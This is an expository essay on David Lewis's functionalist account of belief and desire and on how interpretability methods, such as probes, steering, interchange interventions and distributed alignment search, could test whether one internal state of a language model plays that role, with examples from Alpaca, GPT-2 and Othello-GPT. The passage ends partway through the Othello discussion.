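# Interpretability evidence for states that play the roles of belief and desire in language models

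## Defining belief and desire by their roles, and looking for them inside a model

Functionalism is the view in the philosophy of mind that a state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of what it does, not what it is made of. On this view, a belief is roughly a state that is caused by evidence, leads to further beliefs, and combines with desires to produce action. Philosophers call the typical causes and effects that common sense assigns to a mental state its folk role. The inner state that in fact has those causes and effects is the role's occupant, or realizer. In humans, the occupant is presumably some state of the brain.

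Interpretability researchers study the inner workings of trained neural networks. These include language models, the programs behind chatbots, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers can read, alter and remove a model's internal states while it runs, so they can investigate whether any of those states plays the role of belief or desire in more detail than is yet possible with a brain. The answer depends on how well a state must fit the role, and the American philosopher David Lewis gave an unusually exact account of this.

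### Lewis's method

Lewis developed the account in *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) and *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). His earliest example is a combination lock on a bicycle chain. Being unlocked means being in whatever state is typically caused by setting the combination and typically causes the lock to open when gently pulled. Anyone can know this without seeing inside the lock. Someone who takes it apart finds a row of slotted discs, and learns that setting the combination lines up the slots and that this lets the lock open. Having the slots lined up plays the role, so for locks of this kind, that is the state of being unlocked.

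Mental states are harder to define than locks because the role of each one mentions the others. Lewis uses a detective story to show how several unknowns can be defined together. A detective tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr. Body. On Tuesday night Y set a time bomb in the attic, and seventeen minutes later X met Z in the billiard room and gave him the lead pipe. The detective adds many more details, and the guests know nothing about X, Y and Z except what he has said. If they then learn that the whole story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum. Lewis's point is that this is a deduction, because the detective introduced "X" as a name for whoever did these things, and Plum did them.

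The logic is simple to write down. Let T[X, Y, Z] stand for the whole story as one long sentence. Put variables in place of the three new names and say that something satisfies the result:

∃x ∃y ∃z T[x, y, z]

This is the Ramsey sentence of the story, named after Frank Ramsey. It contains only words that the guests already understood, and it explains the evidence as well as the original did. Lewis adds that exactly one triple satisfies T, since the detective used the names as if each referred to a particular person. "X" then means the first member of that triple, "Y" the second, and "Z" the third.

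Lewis treats common-sense psychology like the detective's story. He collects the platitudes about how mental states, sensory stimuli and bodily responses cause one another, keeping those that everyone knows and knows that everyone knows. He joins them into one statement, replaces each mental word with a variable, and defines each mental state as whatever fills its place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example with pain. Bodily injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to cause a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. With variables in place of the mental words, the theory is that there are states x, y, z and w such that bodily injury tends to cause x, and x tends to cause y, z, w, and wincing or moaning, and pain is defined as the state that fills the place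 of x.

A toy theory of belief and desire, much cruder than the one people rely on, would work the same way. In it, B stands for belief and D for desire. Each is a relation between a person and a proposition, which is something that can be true or false.

- For every proposition p, evidence that p tends to put a person in B toward p.
- For all p and q, if q plainly follows from p, then B toward p tends to produce B toward q.
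- For every p and every action a, D toward p together with B toward "a would bring about p" tends to cause the person to do a.

When the variables x and y replace B and D, the theory becomes the claim that exactly one pair of states stands in these relations. Belief is the first member of the pair and desire is the second. The two are defined together, so a search for belief alone leaves out part of its definition. Lewis concludes that the mental terms either all refer or all fail to refer.

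Lewis did not think anyone ever invented the theory of mind in this way. He calls the story a myth, a term he borrows from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, and says it is a good myth if our mental words mean what they would have meant had it been true. He also came to think the word "platitudes" misleading. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994) he compares folk psychology with grammar, which speakers apply correctly without being able to state its rules. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, which defends and reconstructs Lewis's view, the philosopher Edward Elliott quotes a 1973 letter with the same idea, that it is enough if ordinary people could recognise the principles as something they had believed all along, once someone else had formulated and explained them.

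### How close a fit the definition demands

No real state is likely to fit every platitude, and Lewis builds slack into the method in two places. One is the theory itself. He replaces the conjunction of all the platitudes with a cluster, by which he means a disjunction of all the conjunctions of most of them. If there were only three platitudes, P₁, P₂ and P₃, and two counted as most, the cluster would be

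(P₁ and P₂) or (P₁ and P₃) or (P₂ and P₃).

A few false platitudes then do no harm. But the toy theory above also shows a drawback of counting this way. A state that is set by evidence and leads to further beliefs, but never affects what the person does, would pass with two out of three. Lewis doesn't say how much weight each platitude should get. He does consider whether some platitudes about introspection might be so important that nothing could fail them and still count, but he leaves the question open. A philosopher who thought the same about platitudes linking belief to action would refuse to call a state that never affects action a belief, however closely it followed the evidence.

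A theory may also fail to fit the world exactly. Suppose the detective made one mistake, and Y actually went to the attic at 11:37. Then nobody fits the story as told, but Plum, Peacock and Mustard fit it with that one small correction. They are a near-realization, and Lewis says the names should refer to them. His general rule in 1972 is that the terms name the members of the nearest realization, provided that there is a single nearest one and that it is near enough. He gives no measure of nearness. In *Reduction of Mind* he accepts that the boundary is vague. For example, it may be indeterminate whether the old chemical term "dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen or to nothing. He is confident that folk psychology does much better than phlogiston theory did.

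In 1972 Lewis held that if the story were equally true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of Green, White and Scarlet, the names would name nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two. He had given his reasons in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*. Choosing one of several realizations would be arbitrary, and scientists who propose a theory reasonably hope that only one set of things will satisfy it. He also treated this rule as a claim about language that could be tested by observing whether people who learned of a double realization would call the theory false. By 1994 he had changed his mind and preferred to say that, sometimes or always, the term is ambiguous between the two occupants.

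The change matters for a language model only if two separate states come equally close to playing the whole role of belief. Under the 1972 rule, "belief" would then have no referent in that model, whereas under the later view it would have two. Neither verdict covers a mechanism that plays only a third of the role, which may fall too far short to be a candidate at all.

### One state of belief, many propositions

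There are as many beliefs as there are propositions to believe, so defining each one separately would be hopeless. In footnote 13 of the 1972 paper, Lewis writes that it would be better to say there is one state of belief, which relates people to propositions as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers. Nobody defines 20 degrees and 21 degrees separately. The platitudes about belief, like the toy theory, apply to all propositions at once.

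A search for beliefs inside a model involves two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is which internal state represents a particular proposition, such as that the bridge is closed. The second is what marks that proposition as held true, since the model could also be quoting it, supposing it for the sake of argument or treating it as a goal. A model that processes the sentence "Ana wrongly claims that the bridge is closed" has to represent the closed bridge in some way, but it doesn't have to accept that the bridge is closed. Finding that representation therefore answers only the first question.

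Elliott describes a common picture in which beliefs are sentences in an inner language. One theory explains what each sentence means, and another explains why it is in the "belief box" rather than the "desire box". Lewis thought that folk psychology leaves open whether the mind works like this. In the second half of *Reduction of Mind*, he compares a page of sentences with a map. A sentence cut from the page carries little beyond its own content, whereas a piece of the map that shows one suburb to the east of another also shows their common border and something of their shapes. If belief is more like the map, Lewis says, then "beliefs" is a bogus plural, as in "the blues", and it is the whole system of beliefs and desires that has content.

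A failed search for the one spot that holds the belief about the bridge would therefore not show that the network has no system of belief. The total state of a network causes everything the network does, so if the total state can count as what plays the role of belief, the role is trivially filled. The claim is only worth testing for a smaller state that carries what the model takes to be true and that a researcher can change without changing the grammar, tone or topic of the text.

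### The parts of the role

Common-sense principles about belief describe three roles. The evidential role concerns how beliefs are formed and changed. People who look out of the window and see rain come to believe that it is raining, and most beliefs acquired in this way are true. The inferential role concerns how beliefs affect other beliefs. Someone who knows that the bus crosses a bridge, and learns that the bridge is closed, comes to expect that the bus will not run. The action-guiding role concerns conduct, which belief guides only in combination with desire. Horgan and Woodward (1985) state in *Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay* that a person who desires an outcome, has no overriding desire, and believes that a certain kind of action would bring the outcome about tends to act accordingly.

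All three appear in a 1983 passage by Lewis that Elliott quotes. Round things in front of the eyes typically cause a certain visual state, which typically adds to the person's system of beliefs the belief that something round is there, "with whatever adjustment that addition calls for". If, given the person's beliefs and desires, raising a hand is a good means to an end, those beliefs and desires typically cause an intention to raise it, which typically causes the hand to go up. The decisive requirement for whatever plays the role of belief is that the evidence, the adjustment and the intention all involve the same system of beliefs, so the state that the round object changes must also be the state that the intention draws on.

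Lewis thought that a systematic version of these principles would look much like Bayesian decision theory, the mathematical account of how an ideally rational agent learns and chooses. In that theory a system of belief is a probability function P over the ways the world might be, and a system of desire is a utility function U over the same possibilities. On learning e, the agent moves from P(w) to P(w | e) for each possible world w. Faced with several actions, the agent takes the action a with the highest value of

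Σ P(w | a) · U(w), summed over all the worlds w.

The same P occurs in the rules for learning and for choice, and since it has to obey the laws of probability, a change in one belief forces changes in others. Elliott quotes Lewis calling the theory psychologically unrealistic, and Lewis held that folk psychology treats people as only approximately rational. People forget, overlook consequences and think wishfully, but they still have beliefs. A language model therefore does not fail the test just because it makes reasoning mistakes.

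The role of desire has the same structure. Needs and circumstances cause desires, and a desire for an end, together with a belief about the means, tends to produce a desire for the means. Desires and beliefs together cause action. Common sense also limits what a basic desire can be. Lewis borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a person wants a saucer of mud for no further reason and so makes no sense to us.

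Because belief and desire act together, an action never reveals a belief by itself. A man who leaves his umbrella at home may think the day will stay dry, or he may expect rain and like getting wet. Lewis defines mental states by their typical causes and effects, which leaves room for rare exceptions such as the perfect actor, who behaves all his life as if he had a state that he lacks, and the total paralytic, who has many mental states but can show none. These cases are a good reason not to judge a system by its output alone, especially a language model, which is trained to produce plausible text.

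### The occupant and the property of having one

Functionalists disagree about whether "belief" refers to the state that plays the belief role or to the property of being in some state that plays it. Lewis held the first view, called realizer functionalism, on which belief in humans is some neural state, just as a lock's being unlocked is the alignment of its slots. The second view is called role functionalism. *An Argument for the Identity Theory* already contains the distinction, and Lewis later defended his side of it on grounds of causation. He thought that the property of being in some state or other that plays the role covers very different physical states and is too disjunctive to cause anything. Treating it as a cause would be like saying that a piece of meat is cooked because it was either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora, when the frying alone cooked it.

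Lewis's identity is therefore relative to a kind of creature, so human pain may be one state and Martian pain another. *Reduction of Mind* mentions artificial intelligences that may soon exist, in which states unlike any state of a human nervous system occupy the folk roles. An occupant in a language model therefore does not have to resemble anything in a brain. Role functionalists can agree with all of this, and they also require the system to contain states that interact as the theory says. But if one state played the whole role on some occasions and a different state played it on others, role functionalists would find the same mental property each time, while Lewis would look for something the two occasions share. This flexibility does not help if no state ever plays the whole role.

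### What is inside a language model

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The program first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. No layer replaces a list with a new one. Each adds something to it, so that at every token position there is a running total, and researchers call it the residual stream. If h is the list at one position before a layer, then the list after it is, in outline,

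h + (what the attention heads add) + (what the feed-forward part adds).

An attention head moves information between positions. For a given token, it computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, then adds a mixture of information from those positions in proportion to the weights. When a model is continuing a story that ends "so Ana took the", a head may put a large weight on an earlier sentence about a closed bridge and bring that information to the position where the next word is predicted. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

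The network contains two sorts of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which in ordinary use stay the same from one text to the next. The network computes the activations, which include the contents of the residual stream, as it processes a particular text. Evidence can therefore affect the network in two ways. A sentence in the prompt that reports a closed bridge changes the activations but not the weights, whereas millions of documents that agree on the capital of France changed the weights during training. The activations resemble a person's present awareness of a situation, and the weights resemble standing knowledge. A candidate for belief could lie in either place or in the way they work together.

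### Reading a state and changing it

Since the activations at one position are a list of numbers, they define a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Researchers often find that some property of the text varies along a line in that space, and they call the line a direction. The standard tool for finding one is the linear probe. A researcher collects activations from many texts with known labels, for instance true and false sentences, and fits a simple classifier

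probability of "true" = σ(v · h + b),

in which h is the list of activations, v is a direction, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the classifier also succeeds on texts that played no part in the fitting, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form.

That result does not show that the model uses the information. Activations retain a great deal about the text that produced them, and the true sentences in a collection may differ from the false ones in length, wording or familiarity, so the probe may be picking up one of these. Even a probe that detects only truth may have found a by-product. Lewis illustrated this in 1966, when arguing against the idea that experiences merely accompany physical causes, with a machine's "power on" light, which can correlate perfectly with the current without making the motor go. Decoding can show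 at most that evidence typically brings a state about. The inferential and action-guiding roles concern the state's effects, so researchers have to change the state to test them.

The simplest intervention is steering, in which the researcher adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv, and observes how the text changes. If a push along the supposed direction of truth makes the model treat a false sentence as true, then later layers do respond to that direction. A large α can push the activations into a region that no ordinary text produces, and the resulting behaviour may not reflect how the model normally works. In ablation, the researcher sets a component's output to zero or to its average, or deletes a single direction by subtracting from h its projection on v, and sees which abilities suffer. Lost performance shows that something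 depended on the component, though a crude removal can also damage much else. Unchanged performance does not show that the component was unused, because another component may have compensated for its loss. A finer technique, the interchange intervention, replaces a value inside the model with the one the model computed on a different text.

These tools can test any part of the role, but only one at a time, and a researcher who tests one may never test the others. A probe for truth and an intervention on a choice can both succeed in the same model even if they target unrelated states.

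### Two hypotheses

The common-occupant hypothesis is that one state in a language model plays the evidential, inferential and action-guiding roles of belief together. Suppose a model acting as a travel assistant learns from the prompt that the bridge is closed. If the hypothesis is right, that sentence sets one state, which the model uses to answer a direct question about the bridge, to infer that the bus will not run, and to choose a route for the traveller. A researcher who changed that state to "open" without changing the prompt would change the answer, the inference and the route at once. The parallel hypothesis about desire is that one state represents the traveller's destination, leads the model to intermediate goals and guides its choice of route.

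According to the scattered-roles hypothesis, the model does all of these things, but no single state produces them all. One mechanism might copy the word "closed" from the prompt when a question about the bridge comes up, another might supply the conclusion about the bus from familiar patterns of text, and a third might pick routes that resemble those in similar requests. Each would respond to the prompt, so the model would usually behave as if it had a belief. But intervening on one mechanism would change one kind of output and leave the others unchanged, and the model could say that the bridge is closed while sending the traveller across it. Humans can be inconsistent in the same way, so interventions are needed to tell the two cases apart.

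Whether one state or several seem to play a role can depend on how finely a researcher divides the network. Lewis imagines two mechanical calculators of the same design, in which a switch selects the register that holds the carried number. The switch is set differently in each, so one machine holds the number in register A and the other in register B. He warns against concluding that different states play the role, because in both machines a state of the selected register plays it. Apparently separate mechanisms in a language model might likewise share a description at a larger scale. But some larger descriptions only list alternatives, as "meat from Footscray or Bundoora" does. A researcher who groups three mechanisms under one name has found a single state that plays the role only if the name picks out something that evidence can set and that inference and choice then both use.

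## A formal test of whether one state fills a role

To apply Lewis's definition, a researcher has to compare the causal pattern in the platitudes with the one inside the creature. Causal abstraction is a mathematical framework for making that comparison with a neural network. Its central definition specifies when a simple causal model is a faithful summary of a complicated one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes the framework as a foundation for interpretability and describes steering, concept erasure and activation swapping in its terms.

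### Two models and a mapping between them

The researcher first writes down a high-level causal model, a handful of variables that each have a rule for computing their value from the others. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that any program can take this form. The network is also a causal model, a much larger one whose variables are its activations. The researcher then proposes a mapping that assigns each high-level variable to some part of the network and translates the activations there into values of the variable.

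The interchange intervention tests the mapping using two inputs, a base and a source. In the high-level model, the researcher replaces a variable's value on the base with its value on the source. The researcher makes the same swap in the part of the network that the mapping pairs with that variable. If the mapping is right, the swap has the same effect on the output of the network as on the output of the high-level model.

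Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The task is logical "and". The high-level model copies the first input into V₁ and the second into V₂, and outputs "true" if both are true. The network codes true as 1 and false as 0, and computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
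h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

with a positive output meaning "true". It gets all four possible inputs right. Suppose the mapping says that h₁ is V₁ and h₂ is V₂. Take (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source, and swap V₁. The high-level model now has two true values and outputs "true". In the network, h₁ takes its source value of 0.60 while h₂ keeps its base value of 0.94, and the output is −0.26, which means "false". The mapping fails, although the network's behaviour on the task is perfect.

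The network contains V₁ and V₂, but each hidden unit holds a mixture of the two because the weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the hidden values back by 20 degrees, swaps the first coordinate, and rotates the result forward again, the output is 0.08, and the network agrees with the high-level model.

The strict definition requires agreement for every input and every intervention, which trained networks rarely achieve. Researchers therefore report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

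IIA = (swaps after which the two outputs agree) ÷ (all swaps tried)

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define a separate score for each high-level variable. If every score is 1, every intervention has the same effect in both models. A lower score needs to be compared with a baseline, because when the only answers are yes and no, even a useless swap will agree with the high-level model about half the time.

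### Learning where the variable is

Nobody can find the right rotation by eye in a space of several thousand dimensions. Geiger, Wu and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, finds it by training. The researcher picks a layer and a token position, and starts with an arbitrary rotation R. Some of the rotated coordinates belong to each high-level variable, and the rest form a remainder that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as activity with no bearing on behaviour. The program runs the network on a base and a source and builds a new state

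h′ = R⁻¹(m · Rh_source + (1 − m) · Rh_base)

in which m is 1 for the coordinates of the variable under test and 0 elsewhere. It compares the network's output from h′ with what the high-level model gives after the same swap, adjusts R to reduce the difference, and repeats this over many pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout, so only the researcher's view of the activations changes.

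Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a small network that had learned to detect whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ, written (w = x) = (y = z). With a high-level model that computes each equality and then compares them, the learned rotation reached an IIA of 1.00. None of the assignments of variables to groups of neurons that they tried scored above 0.73.

Their second experiment shows how a search for beliefs could go wrong. They trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. A variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", also scored 1.00. They then learned a second rotation inside the subspace they had found, and it split almost perfectly into a part for the first word and a part for the second. The subspace therefore stored the two words, and later layers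 could work out the relation from them. The equality variable in the small network did not split like this. Similarly, a state that seems to represent the conclusion that the bus will not run might hold only the words, before the model has drawn the conclusion from them.

### An application to Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied an extended version of the method, which also learns how many coordinates each variable needs, to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, and then gave a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85 percent of the time.

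The researchers wrote four high-level models that each solve the task perfectly, so correct answers alone could not distinguish between them. They searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, at each token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt.

| What the high-level model computes on the way to the answer | Highest IIA |
|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 |
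| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 |
| The midpoint between the limits, to compare with the price | 0.70 |
| The interval as a single item | 0.72 |

Random rotations scored about 0.50 for the two models in the upper rows and 0.60 for the other two, so the gap is real, though smaller than the raw scores suggest. The transfer tests are stronger evidence. A rotation learned with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 scored 0.95 with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. Another scored 0.83 after the researchers changed the required answers from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". They also ran the search on a model of the same design with random weights. Its scores reached at most 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer, and fell to zero on the transfer tests.

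The price and the limits therefore set an internal state in Alpaca, which helps determine the answer. This covers part of the evidential role and one effect. "Yes" and "True" are two wordings of the same verdict, so the experiment did not test whether the state also serves another purpose, such as deciding whether to buy the item.

### The belief role as a causal model

The toy theory of belief and desire becomes a high-level model with five variables. E is the evidence, B the belief, D the desire, I the inference and A the action:

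B = f(E)
I = g(B)
A = c(B, D)

In the travel assistant, E is the sentence in the prompt about the bridge, and B is either "open" or "closed". I is the answer to whether the bus will run. D is the traveller's destination, either a museum across the river or a park on the near side, and A is the recommended route. If D is the museum, c gives the bridge when B is "open" and the ferry when B is "closed". If D is the park, c gives a walk along the bank for either value of B.

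Under the model, if the traveller wants the museum, swapping B from "open" to "closed" should change both the answer about the bus and the route. If the traveller wants the park, the same swap should change only the answer about the bus. Swapping D should change the route but not the answer about the bus, since wanting to see a museum is no reason to think that a bus is running.

The scattered-roles hypothesis has a model of its own:

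B₁ = f(E), B₂ = f(E)
I = g(B₁)
A = c(B₂, D)

The two models give the same answers to every ordinary prompt, because the same evidence sets B₁ and B₂ to the same value. They differ when a researcher changes one state without changing the evidence. Swapping B₁ would change the bus answer but not the route. In a demanding experiment, researchers would learn the rotation for B using only answers about the bus, then test it on routes.

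### A worked example with invented numbers

No one has run the following experiment, and all its numbers are invented. A researcher prepares 100 pairs of prompts. In each pair the traveller wants the museum, the base prompt says that the bridge is open, and the source prompt says that it is closed. After the researcher swaps the supposed B, both the bus answer and the route ought to change every time. The results are:

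| | Route changes | Route stays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus answer changes | 55 | 35 | 90 |
| Bus answer stays | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The IIA is 0.90 for the inference and 0.60 for the action. These scores guarantee only that both outputs changed in at least 50 of the 100 pairs. If the two outcomes were independent, the expected number would be 54, and the researcher finds 55. The route changed in 61 percent of the pairs where the bus answer changed and in half of the ten pairs where it did not, so success with the inference barely predicts success with the action.

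Two scores of 0.90 would prove little if they came from separate searches. One search might find a state in layer 12 that controls the bus answer, and the other a state in layer 20 that controls the route. These could be B₁ and B₂. Evidence for a common occupant has to come from swapping one state and recording both outputs from that same swap for each pair.

But the 35 pairs in which only the bus answer changed do not refute the common-occupant hypothesis either. The route may depend on a separate state that the swap didn't change. Or the swap may have changed B, but the decision step c failed to respond, for instance because the model tends to recommend the bridge to anyone who mentions the museum. To separate these explanations, the researcher can leave the activations alone and rewrite the sentence in the base prompt to report a closed bridge. Suppose this changes the route in only 62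 pairs, including the 60 that the swap changed. Then the swap affected the route nearly as often as real evidence does, and the decision step explains most of the remaining failures. If rewriting the sentence instead changes the route in 98 pairs, the decision step works well, and the swap missed something that normally carries the information to it.

Similarly, on 1,000 examples that Alpaca got wrong, the IIA for the two-limit model still reached 0.71. Wu and colleagues think Alpaca may use the same internal mechanism on these examples and narrowly miss the correct output.

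### Dormant pathways

A successful swap may also mislead, because it can produce the expected behaviour through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a toy network that has three hidden units, h₁, h₂ and h₃. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the signal travels through the third.

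Swapping along the diagonal between the first two units, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, changes the units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network would give for an input of 5, but the third unit, which carries the input, still holds 1. The swap took the difference between the two inputs from the idle first unit and used it to activate the dormant second unit.

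The same thing can happen in a language model because its feed-forward layers compress their activations. In GPT-2 Small, each feed-forward layer computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them into the 768 of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used sentences in which two people go to a shop, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. They used distributed alignment search to look in one feed-forward layer for a direction that recorded the order of the two names. Swapping values along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent. When they removed the component of the direction that the compression discards, the reduction fell to 13.5 percent. Swapping all 3,072 numbers at once made the model slightly more confident in the correct name.

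A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. The swap reduced the preference by 140.7 percent on average, which reversed it, and still reduced it by 127.5 percent after the removal of the component that the relevant later heads ignore.

In the bridge experiment, a swap through a dormant pathway could change both the bus answer and the route. The swapped state would still not fill the belief role, because it has no effects in normal use.

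Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check is faulty. Makelov and colleagues regard the third unit of the toy network as the right place to swap. But if the check strips from that unit's direction the component that the output weights ignore, a swap from 1 to 5 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct unit loses 80 percent of its effect and fails. Wu and colleagues also argue that inputs generally make activations vary in ways that later layers ignore, so overlap with the ignored dimensions is a normal feature of the geometry of representations. They add that the swaps in GPT-2's feed-forward parts changed the actual answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases, although the model does the task correctly 91.6 percent of the time, and they take this as a failure to find any structure at all. Makelov and colleagues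 had defended their measure by arguing that several components contribute to the same signal, so one that shifts the odds this far matters even if it cannot change the answer alone.

The reply does show that losing its effect once the ignored component is removed is not enough reason to reject a direction. Requiring instead that some input could produce the altered activations would not help. Inputs to the toy network give only triples of the form (x, 0, x), so the good swap, which yields (1, 0, 5), fails this test just as the bad one does. The result from swapping the whole feed-forward part is harder to answer because it does not depend on how the direction is split up. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer might contain two representations of name order that cancel out exactly in normal use. But they expect the effect to appear in every feed-forward part that lies between two communicating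 components, and they find it implausible that all of these contain such pairs. Their examples are a good reason to look for B in the residual stream and to identify which components write to the state and which read from it.

### Mappings that are too flexible

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, which are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be nonlinear, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any high-level model that solves the same task. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are, and that the network solves the task. It also assumes that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, that every output can be reached from every layer, and that the order of computation in the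 network is compatible with the order in the high-level model.

Roughly speaking, if a layer keeps all inputs distinct, a flexible enough mapping can recover the input from the activations, compute the high-level model's output after the swap, and produce activations that lead to that output. The mapping then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues used a similar task with names and a high-level model whose one variable is the order in which the names appear. With non-linear mappings, they reached an IIA of 100 percent on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear mappings scored close to perfect only once the model had finished training, and their scores roughly followed its improvement at the task. The non-linear mappings scored poorly when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences.

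Applied to the bridge, the theorem implies that, with an unrestricted mapping, both the common-occupant model and the scattered-roles model would be true of any network that satisfies the assumptions, so a perfect score would not be evidence for either.

Restricting the mappings to linear ones does not always leave only one high-level algorithm that fits a network. Méloux and colleagues showed that many can fit the same network. Wu and colleagues found a simple case in Makelov's toy network, which in effect computes x − x + x, so there are two ways to describe how it copies its input. Sometimes the overlap is harmless, as when Alpaca fits both a model with one limit and a model with two, because the first is part of the second.

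It is a problem if a large subspace contains B₁ in one half and B₂ in the other. Swapping the whole subspace changes both the bus answer and the route, so the common-occupant model scores perfectly. Swapping one half changes only one output, so the scattered-roles model scores perfectly too. The larger description just groups two mechanisms under one name. Neither mechanism plays the whole role, so this is not the double realization that worried Lewis in 1972. To rule this out, a researcher can repeat the second step of the BERT experiment and look for a smaller part of the subspace that controls the inference but not the action.

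### Which states are natural enough to name

Each side in these disputes needs some limit on what counts as a variable. Makelov and colleagues require that the network use the state in its normal operation, which they check by tracing what writes to it and reads from it. Wu and colleagues rely on high IIA and on learned mappings that transfer to new inputs. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers can't avoid assuming something about how networks encode information. They suggest using linear mappings where there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise balancing a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, though they know of no principled rule for doing so.

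Lewis's view has the same kind of limit, since he would not count a disjunction such as "fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora" as a cause. A state should count as a belief only if its occurrences have something in common besides playing the role. An elaborate non-linear mapping can violate this requirement without anyone noticing, because the activations it maps to "closed" may have nothing else in common.

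Linearity is a convenient but imperfect substitute for naturalness in this sense. Makelov's misleading direction is a straight line in activation space, yet it joins two unrelated components. Sutter and colleagues also cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and there is no obvious reason why belief could not be one of them. Success on new cases is probably the better guide. If a mapping learned from prompts about bridges also works on prompts about trains and shops, the state it picks out has something in common across those cases.

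Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they see causal abstraction as compatible with this pluralism. The common-occupant hypothesis can still hold under pluralism, because it requires only that, under some reasonable restriction chosen before the results are known, one state controls both the inference and the action and does not split into parts that control them separately. Pluralism becomes a problem if two equally good decompositions of the same activations lead to different conclusions about this, as rival feature dictionaries might.

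## The board state in a model trained on Othello moves

Researchers can more easily test a candidate for belief when they know exactly which facts it should represent. A board game has a definite state after every move, and a simple program can compute it. For this reason, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained language models on chess games written as lists of moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied the idea to Othello, a simpler game, and examined the network's internals.

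In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if the new disc traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so the move that placed it doesn't determine its current colour.

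Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square except the four in the centre. Each word gave the square where a disc went, but not the disc's colour or which discs it flipped. The network started with random weights and was trained only to predict the next word. It never received the rules or a picture of the board.

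One version of the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and the other on about 110,000 tournament games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time and the second's 5.17 percent, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and trained a network on the rest. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 percent of the time.

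### Decoding the board and editing it

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best error rate for linear probes on the random-move network was 20.4 percent, not much better than the 26.7 percent they reached on a network with random weights. Probes with one extra layer reached 1.7 percent on the random-move network and 9.4 percent on the tournament network. A probe with an extra layer could in principle work out the board on its own from traces of the moves, but its error on the network with random weights stayed above 25 percent, so training had put something about the board into the activations.

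To test whether the network uses the decoded board state, the researchers changed the state of one square, say from white to black, by adjusting the activations at the latest move in small steps that shifted the probe's output toward black. They edited five successive layers because a single edit did not last. In one example, the next layer restored the original colour, presumably because the moves in the input still implied it.

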